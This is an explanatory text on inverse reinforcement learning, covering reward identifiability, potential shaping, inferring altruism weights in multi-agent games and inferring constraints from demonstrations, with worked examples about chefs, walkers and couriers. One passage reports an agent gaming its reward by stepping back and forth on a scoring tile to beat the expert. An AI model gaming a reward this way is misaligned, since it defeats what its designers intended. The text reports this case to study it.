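Suppose a helper is holding an onion. She can put it in her own pot, which earns her 3 points at once, or on a bridge to her partner's kitchen, which earns her none. Her partner already has two onions in his pot, so he picks up the third at the next step and finishes a soup at the step after that. The helper's discount factor γ is 0.5, which means that a reward counts for half as much if it arrives one step later. (A realistic γ would be closer to 1, but 0.5 keeps the arithmetic simple.)

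The helper shares 73 per cent of the time. If she follows softmax choice with β = 1, sharing must be worth 4 points to her, one more than she gives up. At least three reward functions would make it worth 4:

| What she finds rewarding | Onion reaches the bridge | Partner picks it up | Partner finishes the soup | Worth of sharing when she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting onions on the bridge | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
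| Her partner having an onion | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 |
| Her partner's soup | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0.25 × 16 = 4 |

Only the soup reward depends on her partner's payoff. If a soup earns him 20 points, the soup reward corresponds to a trade-off weight λ of 0.8. A helper who only likes putting onions on the bridge could have a λ of zero. A mixture of the two rewards, such as 2 points for the bridge and 8 for the soup, also explains her behaviour. The networks that Oliveira and colleagues trained had no input for the other chef's soup, so they could not have represented the soup reward.

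The three rewards imply different behaviour by the helper once the partner's stove is broken and he no longer needs onions. The partner might still pick up the onion out of habit, or he might leave it on the bridge. The table shows how often the helper would share in each case.

| What she finds rewarding | Partner makes soup | Partner takes the onion, stove broken | Partner leaves the onion |
|---|---|---|---|
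| Putting onions on the bridge | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Her partner having an onion | 73% | 73% | 5% |
| Her partner's soup | 73% | 5% | 5% |

An observer who has only seen the working kitchen can't tell which row describes her.

### Potential shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a general way to produce such alternatives in 1999. Give every state s a number φ(s), called its *potential*, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

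r′ = r + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

This is *potential shaping*. To turn the bridge reward into the reward for her partner having an onion, let φ be −8 when the onion is on the bridge and 0 in every other state:

- Helper puts the onion on the bridge: 4 + 0.5 × (−8) − 0 = 0
- Partner picks it up: 0 + 0.5 × 0 − (−8) = 8
- Helper puts the onion in her own pot: 3 + 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 3

Giving the state in which her partner holds the onion a potential of −16 moves the reward on again, to the finished soup.

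Shaping leaves the policy unchanged because the potentials cancel. Entering a state adds γ times its potential, and leaving it one step later subtracts its full potential, discounted by γ. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and shaping subtracts it from every option. If the helper's starting state had a potential of 2, using her own pot would be worth 1 instead of 3, and sharing would be worth 2 instead of 4. Sharing would still be better by 1 point, so she would still share 73 per cent of the time.

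Ng, Harada and Russell showed that shaping preserves the optimal policy in every environment, as *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) recounts. The rewards in the table lead to different choices when the partner leaves the onion on the bridge because the table omits part of the shaped reward. The shaping formula also gives the helper 0 + 0.5 × (−8) + 8 = 4 points for each step on which the onion stays there. Receiving 4 points at every step from then on is worth 8 when the onion reaches the bridge and 4 when the helper makes her choice, so with these points included she would keep sharing.

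A helper who only wants her partner to have an onion gets no reward from those steps. They never occur in the working kitchen, so no recording could show how she would value them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) list this as a separate ambiguity in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, because demonstrations don't constrain the reward in situations the agent could never have reached.

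### How much a policy leaves open

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which reward functions fit a given policy. They assume a softmax agent whose β is known. For each state s, choose any number v(s) to stand for the total reward the agent expects from there on. Exactly one reward function then produces both those numbers and the observed policy:

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

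Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The demonstrations reveal π but give no information about v. In a kitchen with 100 states and 5 actions, a reward function consists of 500 numbers. The policy supplies only 400, because the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 100 numbers undetermined, one for each state, and more recordings only make the 400 more precise.

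An agent that never makes a mistake reveals even less, because an observer learns which action it ranks first but not by how much. Cao and colleagues point out that a reward for doing whatever the agent did, and nothing for doing anything else, would then fit its behaviour. An observer could not learn from that reward why the agent made those choices.

How much this matters depends on what the observer wants the reward for. Skalse and colleagues call an ambiguity tolerable if every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer to the question at hand. Someone who wants a robot to do the helper's job in the same kitchen can use any of the three rewards, but the three don't all lead to the same answer about whether she cares about her partner.

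Asking people to compare whole recordings may not help either. Under all three rewards, a recording is worth 4 points if the helper shares and 3 if she uses her own pot, so the comparisons would come out the same under each. Short clips are more informative. A clip that stops when the onion reaches the bridge is worth 4 points to someone who likes putting onions there, and nothing to someone who is waiting for the soup.

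Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons between clips of any length would determine the reward for everything that can happen in the environment, but only if people make mistakes. Someone who always picks the better clip reveals only a ranking. If they instead pick it 60 per cent of the time in one comparison and 95 per cent in another, those rates also show how much better it is in each. But the mistakes have to follow the softmax formula, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people are unlikely to fit such assumptions perfectly.

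### Observing the same reward under other conditions

A second helper with the same reward function but less patience would give the observer new information. If her γ were 0.25, sharing would be worth 4 points under the bridge reward, and she would share 73 per cent of the time. Sharing would be worth 2 points if she wants her partner to have an onion (27 per cent) and 1 point if she wants him to finish the soup (12 per cent). How often she shared would therefore show which reward the two helpers had in common.

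Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two agents have the same reward function but different discount factors, or act in environments that respond differently to their actions, their policies can together determine the reward up to an additive constant, which never affects a choice.

The two environments have to differ in the right way. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the method fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another potential in the second produces the same false reward, because that reward then fits both agents.

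Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. With two environments, each state has two unknown values of v, one for each environment. Each pair of state and action gives one equation, because its reward must be the same in both environments. If the *rank* of these equations (the number that are independent) is one less than the number of unknowns, only the harmless constant remains undetermined.

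Rolland and colleagues ran the test on 100 pairs of randomly generated environments with 18 states and 5 actions. That makes 36 unknowns, and the rank was 35 every time. So two environments that differ at random tend to be enough. But realistic environments often have a part that changes independently of what the agent does, like the weather. The test then fails, and no number of agents will identify the reward. A helper who loves rain and one who hates it will cook in the same way, because neither can affect the weather. Likewise, if nothing a helper does in the kitchen affects her partner's health, her choices there won't show how much she cares about it.

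This ambiguity doesn't always prevent prediction. Rolland and colleagues simulated agents crossing a grid in a wind the agents could not influence. The researchers could not identify the reward, but after observing four agents in different winds, they could compute the best policy for any other pattern of wind. The agents might have an unknown preference for northerly winds, but it would not affect their choices unless they could control the wind.

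An observer can also narrow the range of possible rewards in advance. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, identifying the reward required a rank of 799, but Rolland and colleagues found a rank of 552 because the firm's productivity varied independently of its decisions. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, two firms were enough to identify it exactly. An observer who made the same kind of assumption in the kitchen, but left the partner's soup out of the features, would also get an exact answer, but it might be wrong.

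Because two people with exactly the same reward function would be hard to find, Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one agent adapt as its environment changes. An observer who can choose the changes needs few of them. The algorithm in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) can place the agent in any environment, and the number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. In the kitchen, two changes are enough to separate the three rewards, namely breaking the partner's stove and asking him to leave onions on the bridge.

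### When a learned reward fails to transfer

Without such variety, a reward that fits perfectly in one environment can be useless in another. Suppose the partner picks up half the onions from the bridge and throws the rest away. One helper gets 8 points of satisfaction from each onion the partner picks up and none from those he throws away. Another enjoys seeing onions wasted, and gets 8 points from each one thrown away and none from those picked up. Both average 4 points per onion shared, so they share equally often. If the partner starts picking up every onion, sharing becomes worth twice as much to the first helper and nothing to the second.

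Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever a new environment responds differently to the agent's actions, a reward that perfectly explained the old behaviour can imply anything. Their proof requires the reward to depend on what happens after an action. If it depends only on the current state and the action, reward can't be moved between outcomes in this way, although shaping is still possible.

Limited data create a further problem. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) illustrates it with two states, one good and one bad, and an agent that wants to be in the good one. In one environment the agent's actions have no effect, so it acts at random. In another they have hardly any effect, so it acts almost at random. The opposite reward, for avoiding the good state, explains the behaviour perfectly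 in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second.

These two environments pass the rank test however small the effect is, so an observer with unlimited data could rule out the opposite reward. But with a realistic number of demonstrations, the observer could easily miss the tiny difference in behaviour. If the observer then uses the opposite reward in a new environment, where an agent in the good state can choose to stay or leave, the agent will tend to leave.

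Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how much the environments differ. They prove that a reward learned from two agents transfers to any environment, within a small error, if the agents' own environments differed enough and the reward fits both agents closely. For a reward learned from a single agent, they guarantee transfer only for small changes in the environment. Oliveira and colleagues tested a reward from one kitchen in a very different task, their donation game, and by this standard that transfer requires additional evidence.

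### Separating altruism from an agent's own wants

When an agent may care about others, an observer has to work out both what it wants for itself and how much weight it gives to what others want. Villin and Dimitrakakis, whose paper appeared at the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems in 2026, use this formula for each agent:

total reward = own reward + λ × average of the other agents' own rewards

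With two agents, this is the utility formula from the 10-for-20 choice, except that the observer no longer sees the payoffs and has to infer them too. If every agent has a λ of −1, their total rewards always add up to zero, so one agent can gain only if others lose. If each of n agents has a λ of n − 1, they all want the same thing.

Watching a single group leaves the rewards ambiguous even if the observer knows every λ, because shaping can still change each agent's own reward without affecting anyone's behaviour. Villin and Dimitrakakis solve this by watching the same agents in different groups. An agent's partners are part of its environment, so giving it a partner who acts differently changes what its actions lead to, as moving it to a new environment would.

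The rank condition also applies to multiple agents. Each agent's partners must behave differently enough between its two groups that the agent's behaviour in both determines its expected future rewards up to an added constant. For example, observing a helper with a second partner who cooks exactly like the first would reveal nothing more about the helper's rewards.

Pairing the helper with a second partner can also reveal λ. Suppose her first partner values a soup at 20 points. She may share with him because her λ is 0.8, or because her λ is zero and she likes putting onions on the bridge. Her second partner values a soup at only 5 points. If her λ is 0.8, sharing with him is worth 0.25 × 0.8 × 5 = 1 point to her, and she will share 12 per cent of the time. If she just likes putting onions on the bridge, she will still share 73 per cent of the time.

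The partners also need to appear in more than one group, because the observer has to know how much each partner values a soup. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if every agent appears in two groups that meet the rank condition, their behaviour determines each λ exactly and each agent's own reward up to a constant. Adding one agent to the original group can be enough. For example, if a third chef joins two others and they work in pairs, there are three possible pairs, and each chef appears in two of them.

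If the observer has one agent's λ wrong, the proof considers which other errors could hide the mistake. A wrong estimate of that agent's own reward might hide it in one group, but not in another where the partners want different things. Wrong estimates of the partners' rewards might also hide it, but they would no longer fit the partners' own behaviour. Wrong estimates of expected future rewards can't hide it, because the rank condition allows those rewards to differ only by a constant.

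This argument assumes that the partners prefer some outcomes to others. If a partner is equally satisfied whatever happens, caring about him doesn't change what the helper does, so no observer could learn her λ from how she treats him. Villin and Dimitrakakis also acknowledge that the rank condition is hard to check in practice, especially when agents make mistakes or β is unknown. They recommend collecting data from whatever groups are available and using Bayesian methods to express the remaining uncertainty.

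### Two Bayesian methods

The *direct reward posterior* extends Bayesian IRL to groups. It proposes an own reward and a λ for every agent, then predicts how those agents would play together by assuming a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each agent makes softmax choices given how the others behave. It scores each proposal by the probability of the demonstrations under that equilibrium, averaged over possible values of β. Finding a new equilibrium for every proposal takes a lot of computation.

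The *policy-oriented reward posterior* avoids this by reversing the order. It estimates the agents' policies from the demonstrations, without considering rewards, and then looks for rewards under which those policies would be nearly optimal. The weight it gives to a set of rewards is proportional to:

prior × exp(−c × gap)

The gap measures how far the policies are from optimal, and c sets how strictly the method penalises it. Villin and Dimitrakakis tried two versions. The *imitation gap* is the most that any agent could gain by changing its policy while the others kept theirs. The *stability gap* is the largest discrepancy between any agent's policy and the softmax response to the others' policies. It takes less time to compute because it needs neither an equilibrium nor a best response. In one set of tests, Villin and Dimitrakakis report average times of 384 seconds for the stability gap,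 684 for the imitation gap and 6,200 for the direct method.

The policy-oriented method tolerates departures from equilibrium, but the stability gap is still defined relative to softmax choice. The method therefore makes an assumption about how agents behave, although Villin and Dimitrakakis describe it as free of such assumptions.

### Results in random games

Villin and Dimitrakakis first tested the methods in randomly generated games with 512 states. Three agents out of four played at a time, so there were four possible groups. Each agent's λ was a random number between −5 and 5. Every method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each, either all from one group or divided equally among the four. The table shows the errors in the estimates of λ, on a scale where 1 is the error expected from random guessing.

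| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-oriented, stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Policy-oriented, imitation gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |

With the stability gap, using several groups reduced the error by a factor of nearly 15. Two earlier methods, which learned from one group, had errors of 0.855, barely better than guessing, and 3.313, much worse than guessing.

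The direct method gained far less from additional groups. The difference between 0.059 and 0.040 is less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns what the data can establish without a prior, because the direct method had a prior to help it choose among rewards that fitted equally well. The simulated agents also behaved exactly as the method assumes, which would have given it an advantage it might not have with people. In four-player games the method was less reliable, and it got worse with more recordings. Villin and Dimitrakakis think it got worse probably because equilibria are harder to fit to larger datasets.

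The errors are squared, which makes small ones look smaller. If a random guess is equally likely to fall anywhere between −5 and 5, an error of 0.024 means that a typical estimate of λ is off by about 0.6. That is precise enough to distinguish a very generous agent from a hostile one. But among the American students Delton and colleagues studied, the average λ was only about 0.3 higher for a friend than for an acquaintance, and the method could not reliably detect a difference that small.

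Even with several groups, Villin and Dimitrakakis's results depended on reasonable assumptions as well as on the data. When the prior over rewards was very narrow or very wide, both the direct method and the stability gap recovered λ and the agents' own rewards poorly. With an almost flat prior, estimates of the agents' own rewards were no better than random guesses. Inference was also difficult when the agents acted almost at random or almost perfectly.

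### A partner with adjustable kindness

The second test used a simulated kitchen with 3,420 states, in which two of three chefs worked at a time. One chef was rewarded for delivering soups, one for cooking them, and one for both. All three were slightly antisocial, with a λ between −0.25 and 0. Villin and Dimitrakakis gave each learner 1,000 recordings and then replaced one of the chefs with an AI partner. The partner combined the learned rewards of the chef it replaced and the chef it worked with, using a λ that the researchers set between −8 and 8. The remaining chef pursued only its own reward.

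A perfect learner would produce a partner that behaved like one with the chefs' true rewards. The table shows how much each learner's partner differed from this ideal in its behaviour and in the remaining chef's expected reward.

| Learner | Error in the partner's policy | Error in the chef's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stability gap, three pairs of chefs | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| Stability gap, one pair | 0.340 | 0.330 |
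| Behaviour cloning | 0.188 | 0.548 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.254 | 0.450 |

Oliveira and colleagues did not make this kind of comparison with imitation. The reward learner did much better than behaviour cloning when it had data from three pairs. With data from one pair, its policy error was larger than that of cloning, although the chef's expected reward was closer to the correct value. To beat cloning on both measures, the reward learner therefore needed demonstrations that separated the chefs' rewards.

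The test was hard for behaviour cloning, which has no parameter for adjusting kindness. A program that copies slightly antisocial chefs will stay slightly antisocial whether the researchers want a λ of −8 or 8. Cloning might have done well if the researchers had wanted only to reproduce the original chefs' behaviour. But an observer may want behaviour that nobody has demonstrated, which is the practical argument for learning rewards.

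MAMQL, an earlier method for learning rewards in groups, failed in a more worrying way. Raising λ was supposed to make its AI partner kinder, but the other chef did no better and sometimes did worse. A higher λ makes the AI put more effort into what it estimates the chef wants, and MAMQL's estimates were often wrong. Its error for the chefs' own rewards was 0.330, compared with 0.016 for the stability gap with three pairs.

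For example, a chef who slightly dislikes a colleague may stand in front of the pot to block it. A learner that underestimates the hostility could conclude that the chef enjoys standing there. If researchers then told an AI to be kind to this chef, it would help keep the pot blocked, and telling it to be kinder would further reduce the number of soups the chef could make. Villin and Dimitrakakis attribute MAMQL's failures to the same confusion between what an agent wants for itself and how it feels about others, though they don't trace them to a particular mistake like this one.

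The kitchen is a less convincing test of measuring altruism. The stability gap had an error of only 0.008 for λ, but every true λ was between −0.25 and 0, so always answering "zero" would have given an error below 0.003, if random guesses again range from −5 to 5. The AI partner didn't need these estimates, because the researchers chose its λ themselves. It needed an accurate account of what each chef wanted, which the method supplied.

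### From simulated chefs to people

All the agents in these tests were simulated using the same model of behaviour that the learners used, and they knew one another's rewards from the start. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this second assumption reasonable for people who know each other well, and explain that agents without this knowledge would change their behaviour as they learned about their partners. Strangers in an experiment have to guess what their partners want. If a helper wrongly believes that her partner needs onions, an observer who knows that he doesn't will wrongly conclude that she shares them because she likes using the bridge.

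The assumption that λ stays the same in every group is harder to defend for people. In Qi and colleagues' study, for example, participants' average λ was positive toward the person closest to them and negative toward the most distant. If λ depends on the partner, changing partners changes both the environment and the quantity the observer is trying to measure. A helper who shares less with her second partner may have noticed that he values soup less, or she may like him less. The theorem cannot distinguish these explanations, because it assumes that λ is the same in both groups.

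λ may change over time, even with the same partner. Participants in the cooking game roughly doubled their sharing after a partner helped them. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest letting altruism depend on what has happened so far, and studying agents that are still learning. Either extension would add unknowns, so an observer would need more varied data to identify them.

The formula also allows for only two motives, an agent's own reward and its concern for what others want. A chef who passes onions because the head chef told everyone to would appear to have a λ of zero and a personal liking for the bridge.

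## Forgone reward as evidence of a rule

In *constraint inference*, a learner looks for rules such as the head chef's. The learner already knows what reward the agent is pursuing, sees it pass up options with a higher reward, and infers that something forbids them. A *constraint* is a limit the agent will not cross for any reward, unlike a cost, which it weighs against what it would gain.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that can reach its goal over either of two bridges. It gets more reward for arriving sooner, and the lower bridge is quicker, but an expert takes the upper one because there is a lion on the lower. An agent trained in a simulator without the lion would choose the lower bridge, and in the real world the lion would attack it. If the agent is shown that the expert gave up reward by taking the slower bridge,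 it can infer that it should avoid the lower one, even without knowing why.

### Ten walks around a lawn

Suppose people walk from a gate to a door. The shortest route crosses a lawn, and several longer routes go around it. An observer who knows that walkers prefer shorter routes calculates that they would cross the lawn on 30 per cent of walks if nothing stopped them. She then watches ten walks, and nobody crosses the lawn.

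Without a rule, each walk has a 0.7 chance of avoiding the lawn, so the chance that all ten avoid it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8 per cent. If a rule forbids crossing, the chance is 100 per cent. The rule makes the observations about 35 times as likely (0.7⁻¹⁰). In general, if unconstrained agents would break a rule with probability p, and N demonstrations all comply with it, the rule makes them (1 − p)⁻ᴺ times as likely.

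The odds of a rule are 35 to 1 only if the observer had thought there was a 50 per cent chance of one, in which case she should now put it at 97 per cent. If she had thought there was a 1 per cent chance, she should now put it at 26 per cent.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how much crossing the lawn saves. If it saved so little that unconstrained walkers would cross on only 1 per cent of walks, ten walks around the lawn would make a rule 1.1 times as likely, and the observer would need about 355 walks to reach a factor of 35. If they would cross on 60 per cent of walks, ten walks around it would give a factor of about 9,500. A larger forgone reward is stronger evidence of a rule, just as it was stronger evidence of concern for a partner. But p also depends on β, so an observer who overestimates how consistently people save steps will infer rules that don't exist.

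### Finding the most likely constraints

The calculation follows from a method that Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed for cases with many possible rules. A constraint can forbid a state (standing on the lawn), an action (running) or a feature (anything that makes noise). Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a model of the environment that includes the payoff but not the unknown constraints. The payoff can be a simple one, such as reaching the goal quickly, or come from IRL on behaviour recorded before the constraints existed.
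2. Predict how unconstrained agents would behave, using the same maximum-entropy model as the taxi study.
3. For each possible constraint, calculate what share of the predicted paths would break it at least once.
4. Discard any constraint that a demonstration breaks, and adopt the remaining one with the largest share.
5. Predict behaviour again with that constraint in place, and repeat until another constraint would hardly improve the match with the demonstrations.

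Choosing the constraint that rules out the largest share of the probability makes the demonstrations as likely as possible. If a constraint rules out 30 per cent of the probability, every permitted path becomes 1/0.7 times as likely, and ruling out more makes the paths that remain even more likely.

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), Chou, Berenson and Ozay looked for paths that would have given the demonstrator more reward, and treated them as unsafe. Scobee and Sastry later added a way to rank the constraints that could explain why the demonstrator avoided such paths.

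The algorithm must add constraints one at a time and stop early, because if it could adopt any combination, it would forbid everything the demonstrators did not happen to do. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) calls the problem ill-posed because many sets of constraints fit the same paths. The step-by-step search may miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that the first two constraints it chooses rule out at least 75 per cent as much probability as the best possible pair. For larger sets, the guarantee never falls below about 63 per cent of what the best set of the same size would rule out.

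In a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the algorithm identified constraints of all three types. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left. The goal was in the bottom-right corner, so agents would hardly ever have made that move even without the ban, and its absence was not evidence of one. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold for adding constraints, the algorithm fitted the data closely but inferred many constraints that did not exist.

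Scobee and Sastry also tested the algorithm on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They learned the payoff from walks without the obstacle, then used the algorithm to explain the detours. It found the obstacle but also marked three squares where people could have walked.

The algorithm doesn't distinguish rules from obstacles. Scobee and Sastry count both a speed limit and an engine too weak to accelerate faster as constraints on a car. Walkers who avoid a lawn may be obeying a sign, blocked by a fence that the observer can't see, or unaware that the lawn leads to the door. The factor of 35 compares a rule only with the absence of any obstacle, not with a hidden fence or ignorance of the route.

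The method also can't learn a rule that people occasionally break. If 99 walkers go round the lawn and one crosses it, a strict ban on crossing gives the data a probability of zero, so the algorithm rejects the ban. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this limitation, and also that their formula is exact only when the outcome of each action is certain. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021) extend the method to uncertain outcomes and estimate how much risk the demonstrator tolerates.

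### Learning constraints with neural networks

Checking every state and action separately is impractical for a robot that can be in a continuous range of positions. In *inverse constrained reinforcement learning* (ICRL), Anwar and colleagues therefore train a neural network to score each combination of state and action between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). An agent first learns to earn as much reward as it can under the current scores. Training then lowers the scores of combinations that appear in the agent's behavior but not in the demonstrators', and the cycle repeats. An extra term in the training objective favors forbidding as little as possible.

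In one test, agents earned 3 points each time they moved onto certain tiles of a track. An unconstrained agent stepped back and forth on one tile and scored more than the expert, which went round the track as the designers intended. After learning constraints from the expert, an agent performed as well as the expert did under the true constraints. An adversarial imitation method, adapted to use the known reward, did equally well.

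The methods gave different results when Anwar and colleagues transferred constraints learned from a simulated four-legged robot to two other agents, a simpler robot with a different task and a copy of the original with two legs disabled. With the ICRL constraints, both agents reached expert-level performance. With constraints from the imitation method or a simple classifier, they broke no rules but earned even less than agents that ignored the rules, so these constraints evidently forbade too much. Avoiding violations is therefore weak evidence that a learner has found the right rule, since an agent that stands still may avoid them too.

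Anwar and colleagues consider only *hard constraints*, which forbid certain actions altogether. A *soft constraint* instead limits the total cost that an agent's policy incurs on average. For example, it might allow 20 lawn crossings a week, so the agent has to choose when to cross.

### Drivers with unknown destinations

With these methods, the observer must know the payoff to tell what an agent gave up. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) avoid this requirement. They consider drivers who have different destinations and tastes but obey the same rules, and infer what is safe from the range of the drivers' behaviour.

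Suppose one driver averages two hard brakes and no close passes per trip, and another averages no hard brakes and two close passes. If both obey the rules, and each rule limits a weighted sum of these averages, then a driver who averages one of each must obey them too. Lindner and colleagues apply this reasoning to all the demonstrations, treating a policy as safe if its average features are a mixture of those in the demonstrations. They prove that no larger set of policies is certain to be safe.

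Behavior outside this set does not necessarily break a rule. A driver who brakes less than any of the demonstrators may be safe, but the demonstrations can't guarantee it. The method therefore does not need to measure forgone rewards, but it cannot distinguish a real prohibition from something nobody happened to want. More varied demonstrations make it less cautious.

Lindner and colleagues tested the method on a simulated road junction. It learned from demonstrations of left and right turns, then had to drive straight on under the same rules. It drove safely, and with about 200 demonstrations it also earned high rewards. When it couldn't find a policy within the safe set, it stopped before the junction. Policies based on ordinary IRL usually avoided crashes but often ignored speed limits and safe distances. The demonstrations were synthetic and always safe, whereas real drivers sometimes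 break the rules.

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) also learns from several tasks and gives conditions under which the learned constraints keep an agent safe on tasks it has not seen. More recent work includes *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) and *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026).

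### When a penalty looks like a rule

Suppose a courier makes 100 deliveries a week. Crossing the lawn saves her 6 minutes on 20 of them and 2 minutes on the other 80. Her employer allows an average of 20 crossings a week, so she crosses on the 20 deliveries where it saves the most time. A second courier makes the same deliveries without a limit, but she dislikes damaging grass and treats each crossing as a loss of 3 minutes. She crosses when it saves 6 minutes and goes round when it saves 2, so the two couriers behave identically. Any loss between 2 and 6 minutes would lead to the same choices.

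Programs that solve constrained problems make use of this equivalence. Instead of maximising reward subject to a limit on cost, they maximise:

reward − k × (cost − limit)

Here k is a *Lagrange multiplier*, which sets how much reward the agent must gain to justify one more unit of cost. The program raises k when the agent exceeds the limit and lowers k when the agent is below it. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 theorem that this problem has the same best value as the original if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly within the limit.

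A total ban is even harder to tell apart from a dislike. A courier who never crosses may be obeying a ban, or may count each crossing as a loss of more than 6 minutes. Similarly, suppose the ten walkers choose by softmax with β = 1, and crossing feels as bad to them as walking 3 extra steps. They would then cross on about 2 per cent of walks, and all ten would avoid the lawn 81 per cent of the time. The observations are 35 times as likely under a rule as under no objection to crossing, but only 1.2 times as likely as under this mild dislike.

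The equivalence is not complete, however. If the employer allows only 10 crossings, the first courier should cross on 10 of the 20 deliveries where crossing saves 6 minutes. No penalty per crossing makes this the only best policy. She would cross on all 20 if the penalty were below 6 minutes and on none if it were above. At exactly 6 minutes, crossing 20 times would be as good as crossing 10. Lindner and colleagues prove that in some environments this problem affects every reward function that IRL could return, so an agent using one might break the rule.

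A single penalty may also fail to explain the behaviour of two people who obey the same limit. Suppose a third courier, also limited to 20 crossings, could save 12 minutes by crossing on each of 20 deliveries and 8 minutes on each of the rest. The penalty would have to be between 8 and 12 minutes to explain her choices, but between 2 and 6 to explain the first courier's. Lindner and colleagues show that there may be no shared penalty that explains every agent's behaviour, even when the learner knows what each agent wants. A shared limit is therefore a better explanation than a shared dislike of crossing when people with very different amounts to gain all stop at the same number of crossings.

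### Whether ordinary IRL is enough

If the right penalty can reproduce a constraint, ordinary IRL might be able to learn that penalty. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth tested this in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). ICRL has to solve three nested problems: which actions are costly, what the multiplier should be, and how an agent would then behave. Hugessen and colleagues point out that doubling the cost of every action has the same effect as doubling the multiplier. A learner that can scale its costs freely can therefore drop the multiplier and learn a single penalty, which it subtracts from the known reward.

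They compared this approach with an established ICRL method on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of part of the space. They measured how much reward each robot earned before its first violation, and how often it broke the constraint at all. A basic version of IRL had significantly fewer violations on three of four summary statistics. Its rewards were generally higher, but not always significantly. After three changes to the training procedure, IRL earned significantly more reward on all four statistics and still had significantly fewer violations on three.

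Hugessen and colleagues also gave one robot demonstrations in which 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the runs broke the constraint. Both methods still learned to avoid nearly all violations, and IRL earned significantly more reward only in the 20 per cent case. Unlike Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, these methods don't rule out a constraint after one violation.

The results varied considerably between runs, and the two methods used different algorithms to train the robots, which may account for some of the difference. Hugessen and colleagues conclude that IRL can compete with ICRL, but not that it is always better. The tests also used the task the robots had learned from, where a penalty and a rule have the same effect.

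Yue and colleagues examined what happens when the task changes. In their example, an unsafe route gives a reward of 2 and a safe one gives 1, and the expert takes the safe route. A penalty of 1.1 on the unsafe route explains this choice, because it lowers that route's value to 0.9. In a new environment, the unsafe route gives 2.1 and the safe one 0.9. The unsafe route is now worth 1.0 after the penalty, so an agent that learned the penalty takes it, while an agent that learned a ban would still take the safe route.

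The demonstrations show only that the penalty is at least 1, just as giving up 10 points so that someone else gets 20 shows only that λ is at least 0.5. A penalty of 50 would have fitted the demonstrations equally well and kept the agent safe in the new environment, but nothing in the data favours it.

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in four simulated grids. They trained both kinds of learner with a reward of 1 at the goal, then raised it to between 2 and 15 and made the agents' movements less predictable. The learned penalties led to unsafe policies in the new conditions, while the learned constraints kept agents safe. Penalties were quicker to learn, though. Their bound on the number of samples needed is larger for constraints by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ is 0.9.

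Hugessen and colleagues had already suggested getting around the problem by treating the learned penalty as a cost with a limit and finding a new multiplier for each new task. The disagreement is therefore partly about how to use what IRL learns. The experiments also favoured constraints because Yue and colleagues had given their expert a hard constraint. If the expert had merely disliked the unsafe squares, an agent that never entered them would have given up rewards the expert would have taken.

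### Raising the price

An observer can find out which kind of agent she is watching by increasing the reward the agent gives up by following the rule. In the courier example, suppose heavier traffic doubles the time each crossing saves. The courier with a limit still crosses 20 times a week. The courier with a 3-minute penalty now crosses on all 100 deliveries, because even the smaller saving has risen to 4 minutes.

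The observer could close some gates so that every route around the lawn takes more steps. The table shows how often four kinds of walker would then cross the lawn, again with β = 1.

| Steps added to every way round | No objection to crossing | Dislike worth 3 steps | Dislike worth 10 steps | Absolute rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 2% | Under 0.01% | 0% |
| 3 | 90% | 30% | 0.04% | 0% |
| 6 | 99% | 90% | 0.8% | 0% |
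| 13 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 90% | 0% |

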